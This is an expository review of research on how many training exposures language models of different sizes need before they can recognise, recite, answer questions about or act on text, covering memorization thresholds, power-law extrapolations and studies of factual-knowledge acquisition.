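# How model size changes the number of exposures a language model needs to learn from text

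## What is an exposure, and when has a model learned from it?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on text instead of writing facts into it, so anything the model later recites, explains or uses without help from the prompt has to come from that training. One pass over a sentence is often not enough, and the model may need to see the same information several times, or several hundred times, before a user could tell that it was in the training text. Larger models usually need fewer passes, but it is hard to say how many fewer because researchers count passes differently and mean different things by "learned".

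Training runs on prediction. Software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. The training program then checks how much probability went to the token that really came next. For a text of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ the penalty, or loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}; \theta)$$

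where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The loss is zero if every correct token had a probability of 1, and it grows as the correct tokens get less likely. Model size, written $N$, is the number of parameters. The range is wide: Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained models as small as 13 million parameters on made-up biographies, while Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, went up to 32 billion.

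To learn from a text, the program computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. It then updates the model by moving every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move. Each update uses the average gradient over a batch of text sequences, and the batch size is the number of sequences in that average. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used an open model called OLMo and batches of 2,048 sequences, so a passage in one sequence supplied 1/2,048 of the average.

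Pretraining starts from random parameters and trains a model on a very large mixture of text. Continued pretraining trains the model further in the same way on new text. Finetuning is a shorter round of training on a chosen set of texts, usually to give a pretrained model a particular skill or style. An epoch is one full pass through a dataset at any of these stages.

### One fact in three forms

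An exposure is a training update on text that states a given piece of information, in any wording.

| Kind of exposure | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| First exposure | The Marrow Street library in Tolvane closes at noon on Thursdays. |
| Repetition (exactly the same words again) | The Marrow Street library in Tolvane closes at noon on Thursdays. |
| Paraphrase (other words, same point of view) | On Thursdays, Tolvane's library on Marrow Street shuts its doors at midday. |
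| Auxiliary view (the same information explained in another form or context) | From a guidebook: "Visitors to the Tolvane town archive should plan around the library that houses it. The Marrow Street building closes at noon on Thursdays, which leaves a Thursday visitor only the morning to work." |

A developer who runs a dataset for three epochs therefore gives the model three exposures to each sentence in it, two of them repetitions.

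The term "auxiliary view" comes from Lee and colleagues, whose own examples were blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer entries in the style of Stack Exchange. The distinction between an auxiliary view and a paraphrase is somewhat unclear. The guidebook passage mentions an archive that isn't in the original sentence, and it is three or four times as long, so a model might learn more from it just because it contains more text. A fair comparison has to be token-matched, meaning that the model trains on the same amount of text about the information to be learned in every condition. Lee and colleagues did this by adding copies of the source text to conditions without auxiliary views.

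Papers also differ in what they count as an exposure. Lu and Zhang count one biography as one exposure. Lee and colleagues count training steps, and a single step could include a document, extra copies of parts of it, or three auxiliary views alongside it. The exposure counts in the two papers are therefore not equivalent.

### Four tests, from easy to hard

The easiest test is recognition, which checks whether the model gives a lower loss to the sentence it trained on than to a similar one it didn't train on, such as one with "Tuesdays" in place of "Thursdays". Recitation, or verbatim memorization, is harder because the model is given "The Marrow Street library in Tolvane" and has to produce the rest word for word. A test of factual recall words the question differently from the training sentence ("Which afternoon can't I borrow a book in Tolvane?"), so reproducing a stored string is not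 enough.

Acting on the information is hardest. For example, a user asks for a plan for Thursday's errands in Tolvane without mentioning opening hours, and the model puts the library before lunch because of the hours it learned in training. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the information is absent from the prompt. In one line of experiments, a model trained only on descriptions of an invented chatbot has to reply as that chatbot would.

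The distance between these rungs can be large even for one model and one set of texts. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, pretrained models on a corpus that contained certain passages up to 256 times. In one of their 8-billion-parameter models, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss, but a test of word-for-word continuation showed no effect until 16 copies.

Reciting and answering come apart more dramatically. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, separate the exact reproduction of a training text from the ability to extract knowledge from it, and a companion paper, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), puts figures on the difference. The models trained on synthetic biographies, then on questions about some of the people, and then had to answer questions about the others. With one wording per biography they got 9.7% right.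 With five wordings and shuffled sentences they got 96.6%. (Mixing the questions in with the biographies from the start also brought a single-wording model above 85%, so the order of training matters too.)

Chang and colleagues measured the effect of individual exposures. After an update on a passage about a fictional entity, the probability the model assigned to the right answer rose most when the test sentence copied the passage, less when it reworded the passage, and least when it combined several statements from the passage.

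Learning a fact and memorizing the text that states it can happen separately. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), who built *FictionalQA*, a dataset of documents about invented events, point out that models very often learn a fact without being able to recite any document that contains it. Conversely, models trained on bare structured outlines of the events fitted them almost perfectly but improved least on the questions. Accuracy also rose on questions about events left out of training, only slightly less than on the rest. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from picking up the general style of the fictional material, which the researchers could have mistaken for knowledge of the events if they hadn't left some out.

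### The exposure threshold

Let $S_c(N, n)$ be the score on test $c$ of a model with $N$ parameters after $n$ exposures, and let $s_c$ be the pass mark that belongs to the test. The exposure threshold is

$$E(N, c) = \min\{\, n : S_c(N, n) \ge s_c \,\}$$

or, in words, the smallest number of exposures at which a model of that size passes. A claim about size is a claim about how $E$ changes with $N$ while $c$ stays put.

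$E$ is harder to measure than to define. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained small models on random strings of 100 zeros and ones, set the pass mark at 90% of the digits predicted correctly, and recorded when a model first reached it. But a model can pass and later fail. Chang and colleagues found that the probability of the right answer jumped after each exposure and then fell as training continued on other text, so testing right after an exposure gives a smaller $E$ than testing at the end of training. More exposures can also make performance worse. When Lee and colleagues repeated documents unchanged to a 7-billion-parameter model, with a batch size of 64, its performance on questions that required inference peaked at around 20 exposures and then fell sharply. If the pass mark is above that peak, no number of repetitions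 is enough, and $E$ does not exist.

The spacing between tested exposure counts also limits how precisely a threshold can be measured. Wei and colleagues inserted their texts 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, which locates a threshold only to within a factor of four. Lu and Zhang doubled the count at each level and interpolated between levels. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) uses a measure similar to $E$: the smallest tested dose of exposure at which a model reaches 90% of the accuracy of a reference model of the same size. That is a sensible choice, but the required accuracy rises with $N$ if larger reference models score higher.

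Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, proposed something close to the claim that large models learn in one exposure. They had finetuned a model on multiple-choice science questions, and the loss curves looked as if it had memorized examples after a single pass. Low loss on the same examples is one of the weakest tests of learning. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), 360-million-parameter models were tested on questions about invented facts. Their accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000. The two studies differ in test and stage of training as well as model size, so the gap between 1 and 1,000 exposures can't be attributed to size alone. Small models can also learn in one exposure. Nguyen and colleagues found that a single-layer model with 57 million parameters did so for some of their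 random strings, after earlier training on other random strings.

Changing $c$ can even reverse the ranking of two models. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes models that respond to a search query by generating the address of a web page. A 0.6-billion-parameter model with 16 exposures to each query-page pair put the right page first for 67.4% of the pairs it had trained on, compared with 64.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model with two exposures. On queries that neither had trained on, the small model scored 14.5% and the large one 22.1%. The small model had scored higher on these new queries, 17.9%, after only two exposures. In this experiment, extra exposures made up for having fewer parameters on the training pairs but not on new queries.

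### What else can pass for an effect of size

Even when $c$ is fixed, five other quantities that differ between studies can each change $E$: batch size, learning rate, the spacing of exposures, the amount of other data, and how far the model had already trained.

When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure raised the probability of the right answer by more, and the gain faded faster. Batch size can also affect whether rewording helps. Lee and colleagues found that, for models of 7 billion parameters and up, paraphrases beat repetitions on factual questions at small batch sizes, but at a batch size of 256 the advantage reversed for two of the model sizes. So if a larger model also trains with larger batches, its results combine the effects of model size and batch size.

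Learning rate is harder to control for, because no way of holding it constant is neutral. Lee and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.00004 for every model. That was a third higher than the rate used in their 7-billion-parameter model's original pretraining, and less than half the rate used for the 13-billion-parameter one. They suspect that using the same rate made them underestimate the effect of size. Giving each model its original rate would have been just as defensible, but the models would then have differed in learning rate as well as size.

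Lee and colleagues delivered an exposure at every training step, while Chang and colleagues delivered one every hundred steps. Chang and colleagues argue that beyond a certain interval, the model completely forgets a fact before seeing it again, so the effects of the exposures never accumulate. At the other extreme, *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) treats a repeat as redundant if the model still retains the text.

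The amount of other data is partly a measure of spacing, because more of it puts the exposures to a passage further apart. Wei and colleagues put the same passages, the same number of times, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and on nearly all tasks the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less from the larger corpus. The form of the other data also matters. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model individual facts and then ten more. Accuracy on the earlier facts ended up below 10% when the later ones came as repeated statements, but stayed between 44% and 48% when the later ones came as varied examples.

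The evidence conflicts on whether prior training helps a model learn from fewer exposures. Nguyen and colleagues found that models which had already memorized one set of random strings needed fewer presentations to memorize the next. Chang and colleagues compared versions of OLMo after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens and found no significant improvement in how much the model gained from an exposure. The results may differ because the first study trained small models on random digits and the second trained a 7-billion-parameter model on English prose. Either way, comparing a small model early in its training with a large one late in its training does not isolate the effect of size.

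Lu and Zhang found that the number format used for arithmetic also affects how many exposures a model needs. Their 40-million-parameter models needed 1.32 times as many exposures to biographies when the matrix multiplications used 4-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, although the overall loss differed by only half a percent. A lab that trains its larger models in a lower-precision format could therefore miss part of a real size effect and see little sign of the problem in the loss curve.

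### One description, how many restatements?

Suppose a developer has written a few pages describing the character an assistant should have, including that it admits its mistakes and does not flatter. The developer has only this description and no demonstrations, which are examples of the behavior itself. The simplest approach is to train the model on those pages several times. Another model can also rewrite them as fifty or fifty thousand paraphrases, or as interviews, case studies and textbook chapters. Whatever mix of these texts the developer uses, the assistant must meet the strictest standard of learning, which is to behave as described, so it fails if it can recite the passage about flattery but still flatters.

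Lee and colleagues recommend auxiliary views for teaching domain knowledge. Across the eleven set-ups they tried for generating the texts, a stronger generator did not teach the model better, but the amount of text correlated with accuracy ($r = 0.68$). They taught research papers, court opinions and medical cases, and they tested with questions, so the same method and number of exposures may not carry over to teaching conduct.

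If $E$ for acting falls steeply as $N$ grows, a developer with a very large model could stop at a handful of restatements. If only the threshold for recitation falls, the same handful would produce an assistant that can recite its description but doesn't act on it. The developer needs to know how many restatements to generate for a model of that size, and how many of them have to be more than paraphrases.

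## How many repetitions does a model need before it can recite a text?

Larger models need fewer repetitions to recite a text. In one set of pretraining runs where the researchers controlled every exposure, a model with 1 billion parameters needed about 64 repetitions and a model with 8 billion needed about 16. It is less clear whether the number keeps falling at that rate in models ten or fifty times larger.

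### Early measurements

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) counted the passes over a dataset, $T(N, \tau)$, that a model needs to memorize a fraction $\tau$ of it. This is the exposure threshold $E(N, c)$ for a test that the model passes when its top guess for the next token is correct at no less than a fraction $\tau$ of the positions in the training text.

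They trained six sizes of model, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on WikiText-103, which holds about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. With $\tau$ at 0.9, $T$ fell with every increase in size. With $\tau$ at 0.4, $T$ barely changed, because every model reached that threshold within the first few passes. The measured effect of size can therefore be large or almost zero, depending on $\tau$. Learning rate did not explain the result, since larger models still reached 90% in fewer passes when the learning rate was the same. Overfitting did not explain it either, since larger models generally memorized more of the training text before their predictions on unseen text began to get worse.

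Masked language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, behaved differently from left-to-right models early in training. On WikiText-103, larger masked models were slower to reach values of $\tau$ below a point somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7, but faster to reach values above it. The early slowness of larger models did not appear on a dataset of 39 billion tokens, where Tirumala and colleagues counted updates instead of passes through the data because repeated passes would have taken too much compute. It may be a quirk of small datasets.

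A model that scores 90% on this test is still far from being able to recite the text. The test supplies the true text up to each position, so a wrong guess doesn't affect later ones. If a model got each token right with probability 0.9 and its errors were independent, it would get 50 in a row right only about 0.5% of the time. Many correct guesses also require no memory of the text, because the next word of an ordinary sentence is often obvious.

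In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues tested recitation more directly by prompting finished models with passages from their training data. According to Tirumala and colleagues, the amount of memorized text depended on the size of the model, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prompt. But nobody assigned the copies at random, and Wei and colleagues point out that in such studies it is difficult to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it was repeated or because it was simple.

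In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) controlled the number of exposures by training 19 pretrained models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to be in their original training data. After one exposure, almost all the models could distinguish these sentences from new ones with high accuracy, even when the new sentence differed by a single synonym. Reciting the second half of a sentence from the first half took more exposures. One was far from enough, two were enough for the best models (typically the larger ones), and three were enough for most. Larger models therefore needed about one fewer exposure.

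These counts are low partly because Orhan made the task easy. The sentences were short, the test came straight after training, and Orhan tuned the learning rate and batch size for the best memory. When a 6-billion-parameter model then trained on news text, its ability to recite the sentences dropped sharply within about ten updates, but it could still recite some of them almost perfectly after 100,000 updates.

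Recognition is much weaker when the exposures are scattered through pretraining and the test comes at the end. Wei and colleagues inserted some passages from little-read books into the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model and left others out. After training on 500 billion tokens, the model had a lower loss on a random inserted passage than on a random omitted one 54% of the time after one exposure, 56% after four, 73% after 16 and 99.6% after 64. (Guessing would give 50%.) Orhan's models were close to perfect on the same kind of comparison after one exposure. So the conditions of training and testing changed the number of exposures needed for near-perfect recognition by a factor of more than 16, which is larger than any effect of model size measured under controlled conditions in this section.

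### Thresholds at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models of three sizes from scratch on 83 billion tokens. About 98% was educational web text, and the rest came from public-domain books in Project Gutenberg. The book text included groups of 500 excerpts, each 8,192 tokens long. All excerpts in a group appeared the same number of times, with the number doubling from one group to the next, from 1 to 128. After training, the researchers gave each model the opening of an excerpt and had it generate the next 500 tokens.

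Xu and colleagues scored the continuations with Rouge-L. This takes the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both the model's continuation $y$ and the true continuation $s$, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the true one:

$$\text{Rouge-L} = \frac{\text{LCS}(s, y)}{|s|}$$

A perfect recitation scores 1. Unrelated passages score about 0.18 because any two English passages share many common words in the same order. With a 500-token prompt, the average scores were as follows.

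| Exposures | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.191 |
| 16 | 0.183 | 0.372 |
| 32 | 0.250 | 0.710 |
| 64 | 0.522 | 0.888 |
| 128 | 0.744 | 0.965 |

The smaller model showed no sign of recitation after 16 exposures, but improved quickly with more. Xu and colleagues put the threshold for "substantial" recitation at about 64 exposures for the 1-billion-parameter model, 32 for the 3-billion and 16 for the 8-billion, but did not specify what score counts as "substantial".

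These figures, including the thresholds of 64, 32 and 16, come from models trained with the standard loss. Xu and colleagues also trained models with the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation so that the model never learns to predict them from that text. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2024) had proposed this loss to limit memorization. When reciting, the model has to guess the skipped tokens, and a wrong guess can lead it away from the original. Skipping 2% of tokens kept scores below 0.4 even after 128 exposures, while the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the standard loss scored above 0.95 on most excerpts.

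The gap between model sizes is much wider for perfect recitation. After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model, given a 50-token prompt, recited 8,000 tokens without a mistake for 248 of the 500 excerpts. The 3-billion-parameter model did so for three, and the 1-billion-parameter model for none. If the standard were perfect recitation of a tenth of the excerpts, the largest model would need 64 exposures and the other two would need more than 128.

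Differences in training settings, rather than size, may explain some of this gap. The largest model had a lower peak learning rate than the other two (0.00022 rather than 0.0003), a tenth as many warmup steps, and ten times the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. Batch size, which can affect recitation, was the same for all three. In separate runs of the 1-billion-parameter model, increasing the batch size from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens raised Rouge-L by up to 0.15 for heavily repeated text, about two-thirds of what the model gained by going from 64 exposures to 128.

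Recitation also depended on where the text appeared in the model's context window, the stretch of text it processes at once. Xu and colleagues replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with text from other books, so that the repeated part always came late in the window. Neither the 1-billion- nor the 8-billion-parameter model could then recite it, even after 256 exposures, and Rouge-L stayed at about 0.18. The larger model still learned something from the repetitions, because its perplexity on the true continuation fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.5 after 256. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and can be read as the number of next tokens that are plausible under the model.)

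Position may matter less for separate documents. Wei and colleagues inserted their passages at random gaps between other documents, with a marker on each side, and their 8-billion-parameter model still began to recite Wikipedia passages after 16 copies. At the same number of copies, it memorized more on every task than their 1-billion-parameter model, and its memorization became measurable after fewer copies. This supports the direction of the effect Xu and colleagues found, but Wei and colleagues tested only two model sizes and quadrupled the number of copies at each step, so their results are too coarse to check its slope.

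### Extrapolating to 70 billion parameters

A power law fits the three thresholds well:

$$E(N) \approx 64 \left(\frac{N}{10^9}\right)^{-0.67}$$

Under this formula, each doubling of model size cuts the number of exposures by about 37%, and a model with 70 billion parameters would need roughly 4. Xu and colleagues suggest 2 to 3, which would require the number to fall faster above 8 billion parameters than they measured below it.

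Neither number is very reliable. The models differ in size by a factor of eight, and the extrapolation is to a model almost nine times larger than the largest of them. The tested counts double at every step, so a measured threshold of 64 could mean a true value anywhere between 32 and 64. Suppose the true thresholds were just above 32 for the smallest model and 16 for the largest. The exponent would then be about −1/3, and a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 8 exposures. If they were 64 and just above 8, the exponent would be about −1 and the 70-billion-parameter model would need only one. Both lines are consistent with the threshold at 3 billion parameters. The estimate could therefore be anywhere from one to eight exposures, even without other sources of error.

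The pass mark is another source of error. In the table above, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.522 at its threshold of 64 exposures, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 0.372 at its threshold of 16. If both had to score 0.5, the larger model would first pass at 32, and the measured reduction would be twofold instead of fourfold. Interpolating between the tested counts gives thresholds of about 60 and 21, an exponent of about −0.5, and a forecast of 7 exposures at 70 billion parameters. With a pass mark of 0.25 the forecast is 3, and with 0.7 it is 8. (Xu and colleagues read their thresholds from a chart that also covered other prompt lengths. Shorter prompts helped the smaller models most, so they would probably shrink the effect of size.)

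The formula also can't hold above 512 billion parameters, where its prediction falls below one exposure.

### What larger models do

The obvious check would be to repeat the experiment of Xu and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter model, and *Apertus* (2025) comes close. It inserted Gutenberg excerpts at different frequencies into the pretraining data of two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and trained both with the Goldfish loss to prevent memorization. Both models stayed at a Rouge-L of about 0.18 however often the excerpts appeared. This shows that the Goldfish loss worked, but it can't be used to estimate how many exposures a model trained without it would need.

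A 70-billion-parameter model can memorize long texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few of them entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Nobody outside Meta can say how many copies of the novel, or quotations from it, were in the training data, so the result doesn't show how many exposures the model needed to memorize it.

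*Democratizing AI* (2025) tested this more directly by continuing to train seven pretrained Llama-family models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles of at least 2,048 tokens. Each group of 200 articles appeared once, four times or six times, and a control group did not appear at all. An article counted as memorized if the model could reproduce the last 50 tokens of the training sequence exactly.

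After six passes, the models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters had memorized less than 1% of the articles on average, while Llama 2 70B had memorized 47% and Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 67%. The 70-billion-parameter models had memorized about 5% after a single pass, which the paper calls "catastrophic memorization". The threshold for memorizing half the articles is six passes or fewer for Llama 3.1 70B and slightly more than six for Llama 2 70B, which fits within the range of one to eight.

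A gradual fall in the threshold could explain the apparently sudden change between 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, although *Democratizing AI* describes the ability as one that emerges at scale. The power law above gives about 12 exposures at 13 billion parameters and 4 at 70 billion, so a test that stops at six would detect the ability only in the larger model. Hans and colleagues provide some support for this reading. They trained Llama 2 7B on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes, and it memorized 84 of them. A model of that size can evidently recite whole articles, but it needs more than six passes.

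The agreement with the extrapolation could still be a coincidence, because the two experiments differ in ways that should change the threshold. In *Democratizing AI*, all the exposures fell within 50 updates, so six passes over an article were about eight updates apart, and the test came soon afterwards. Xu and colleagues trained for about 170,000 updates, so 16 evenly spread exposures would be more than 10,000 updates apart. Orhan's results suggest that the closely packed exposures should be much more effective.

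The Llama models had also been trained on Wikipedia during their original pretraining. The count of six excludes those exposures, so a model that memorized an article "in one pass" may already have been trained on it several or even dozens of times. Before the experiment began, the 405-billion-parameter model could already complete more than 10% of the control articles. The smaller Llama 3.1 models could complete few or none of theirs, but they might still have learned enough to make the next exposure more effective.

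Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) also considered whether a model can memorize a text from one exposure in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They studied Pythia, a family of open models, and counted a text as memorized if the model could continue it verbatim for 32 tokens. For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, 94% of the memorized texts they sampled had occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. At most 6% were rarer, and the model may have seen even those more than once.

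The extrapolation fits the largest model worst. The power law predicts that a model with 405 billion parameters needs about one exposure, but in *Democratizing AI* this model memorized new articles more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models did. The paper attributes this to the training settings, which were the same for all the models and probably wrong for one so large. That is plausible, but the researchers trained the 405-billion-parameter model only once and did not report a run with better settings.

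## How many exposures does a model need before it can answer questions about a fact?

Small models seem to need from about a hundred to many hundreds of exposures to a fact before they can answer questions about it, and larger models need fewer. These counts are rougher than the ones for recitation, because a researcher has to find every sentence that states the fact, however it is worded. A larger model's higher quiz score is also hard to interpret, because the model might learn each fact from fewer exposures or might just have room for more facts.

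### Common facts and obscure ones

The first large-scale evidence came from models that had already been trained. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They tested models with public training data, including the BLOOM family, which runs from 560 million to 176 billion parameters. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. If accuracy rose evenly with the logarithm of the count, it would have passed 50% at roughly 3,000 documents.

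But many of those documents don't state the fact. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. So 3,000 documents might contain about 1,000 exposures, plus however many the software missed.

Models seem to do worse on obscure facts because they saw fewer relevant documents in training, not because those facts are harder for some other reason. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on questions that had few, which both models mostly got wrong.

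Larger models were also more accurate. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest. On questions with fewer than 100, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and concluded that BLOOM would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match human accuracy (their introduction puts the figure for competitive accuracy at $10^{15}$). I would not put much weight on either figure, because the measured models span only about two and a half orders of magnitude in size and the extrapolation to $10^{18}$ covers almost seven more.

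Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, were more pessimistic about obscure facts. They wrote 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. Of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model answered 15% correctly, a 20-billion-parameter model 16%, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 19%. These scores include some guessing, since models often answer "red" when asked for a color and can infer a nationality from a name. They concluded that larger models know facts about less popular subjects, but that models of any practical size would still miss the obscure ones.

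This seems to contradict Kandpal and colleagues, who call scaling highly beneficial for rare facts. Mallen and colleagues suspect that earlier tests mostly covered popular subjects. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Kandpal and colleagues also found that accuracy rises fairly slowly with model size. On their trend, a model would need a quintillion parameters to match human accuracy.

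*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found that OLMo was more likely to recall facts that occurred more often in its training corpus. This relationship held across six checkpoints, appearing early in pretraining and growing stronger later.

### Counting sentences in Wikipedia

BLOOM and GPT-3 trained on different data, so we can learn little about the effect of size by comparing them. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models from scratch on the same five billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with one pass each. They trained a smaller and a larger model of each of four designs: GPT-2, Llama, xLSTM and Mamba2. GPT-2 and Llama are transformers, the design behind most language models, while xLSTM and Mamba2 carry forward a running summary of the text. The researchers' software counted a sentence as an exposure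 to a fact if it named both the fact's subject and its object, under any of their aliases.

The test was a form of multiple choice. To test the capital of Uganda, for example, the researchers wrote one sentence per candidate city ("The capital of Uganda is ...") and took the sentence with the highest probability as the model's answer. Choosing among candidates is easier than producing the answer unaided.

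Christoph and colleagues did not look for the moment at which a model learned a fact. They fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer after $x$ exposures:

$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

The value 0.88 is the same for every model, and means that a model has a 12% chance of being right about a fact it has never met. Each model has its own $\alpha$, and a higher $\alpha$ means that it learns from fewer exposures. Setting $F(x)$ to one half gives an exposure threshold for 50% accuracy:

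$$x = 1.76^{1/\alpha} - 1$$

Christoph and colleagues did not calculate this threshold, but it follows from their curve and appears in the last column.

| Design | Parameters | $\alpha$ | Accuracy, facts in under 1,024 sentences | Accuracy, facts in 1,024 or more | Implied exposures for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209 million | 0.084 | 26.2% | 83.4% | 840 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 0.098 | 28.6% | 87.5% | 320 |
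| Llama | 208 million | 0.103 | 29.1% | 88.7% | 240 |
| Llama | 360 million | 0.120 | 32.7% | 85.4% | 110 |
| xLSTM | 247 million | 0.086 | 26.4% | 79.4% | 710 |
| xLSTM | 406 million | 0.100 | 29.0% | 82.2% | 280 |
| Mamba2 | 172 million | 0.087 | 26.8% | 82.2% | 660 |
| Mamba2 | 432 million | 0.106 | 30.5% | 81.4% | 210 |

In every design, the larger model has 1.6 to 2.5 times as many parameters as the smaller one and needs 2.2 to 3.2 times fewer exposures. The number of exposures needed falls more steeply with model size here than it does for recitation between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

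The ordering is more reliable than the counts. The curve fits common facts badly. For the smaller GPT-2 model, it predicts 51% accuracy at 1,024 exposures and 67% at 100,000, but the model scored 83% on facts with 1,024 or more exposures, so its real threshold is probably well below 840. The counts are also very sensitive to $\alpha$, which depends on the questions. On a larger question set, where every model scored lower, the same calculation gives the larger Llama model a threshold of about 810 instead of 110.

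Size helped only with the less common facts. Among facts that appear in 1,024 or more sentences, the smaller model did better in two of the four designs, but this may be noise because only about 3% of the questions fall in this group. Design mattered about as much as size. The smaller Llama model learned from fewer exposures than the larger GPT-2 and xLSTM models. Christoph and colleagues tested no models above 432 million parameters and leave open whether the trend continues past a billion.

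### What a single exposure does

Chang and colleagues measured the effect of each exposure in larger models. They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inserted descriptions of 120 invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. A third of the descriptions appeared once, and the rest appeared ten times, 100 updates apart. At every update, they measured the log-probability of the correct ending to each test sentence.

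After each exposure, the log-probability rose over several updates, because the training program carries part of each gradient into later updates. The first exposure to a description had the largest effect, and later exposures had smaller effects of roughly equal size.

The gain then faded at a predictable rate. Let $R(t)$ be the fraction of the total gain that remains $t$ updates after the peak that follows the last exposure. Chang and colleagues found that

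$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

For the 7-billion-parameter model at its middle checkpoint, trained on exact repetitions and tested on reworded sentences, $a$ was 0.25. This means the model lost a quarter of its initial gain between the 1st and 10th updates, and another quarter of it between the 10th and 100th. If this trend continued, the whole gain would be gone after about 23,000 updates, or 95 billion tokens, but the researchers stopped after about 1,500 updates of ordinary text.

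If the log-probability of the answer has to rise by $G$ before the model gives that answer, and each exposure adds $g$ after forgetting, the model needs about $G/g$ exposures. It needs fewer when $g$ is larger.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model, whether the description appeared once or ten times and whether its wording stayed the same or varied. Both models started from the same learning rate in this comparison. But Chang and colleagues did not check whether either model would produce the answers, so $G$ is unknown and the result can't be converted into a number of exposures.

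It is less clear whether larger models forget more slowly. On the same test of reworded sentences, $a$ was 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.25 for the larger one, which are close. The projected point of complete loss was 39 billion tokens for the smaller model and 95 billion for the larger one. However, OLMo's usual learning rate at this checkpoint is higher for the smaller model, which could also affect forgetting.

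More parameters increased the gain from each exposure, but more pretraining did not. The learning rate falls during pretraining, which could have explained this. But when Chang and colleagues gave three checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model the same constant rate, the later checkpoints still gained no more than the earlier ones. At the normal rates, the last checkpoint forgot repeated text a little more slowly than the others, but this advantage disappeared at the constant rate.

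The 1-billion-parameter model was an exception early in training. After 168 billion tokens, its log-probabilities fluctuated so much that the forgetting line did not fit on most tests. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain amount of pretraining before it can acquire facts steadily, and that smaller models may need more. If so, comparing two models early in training would exaggerate the effect of size.

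### Answering before reciting

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tracked when models began to answer questions about a text and when they began to recite it. They finetuned Llama and Gemma models on batches that were 5% documents about invented events and 95% ordinary web text. Accuracy on four-option questions rose during the first 500 updates, which amounted to less than five passes through the documents. The strongest models could reproduce the last 50 tokens of every document only much later. Larger models fitted the documents faster and reached higher accuracy on the questions.

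The loss on held-out documents about the same events also fell at first, but it rose again as the models overfitted, while the loss on the training documents kept falling. So training at first improved the models' grasp of the events, or at least of the style, and later mostly improved their memory of the exact wording.

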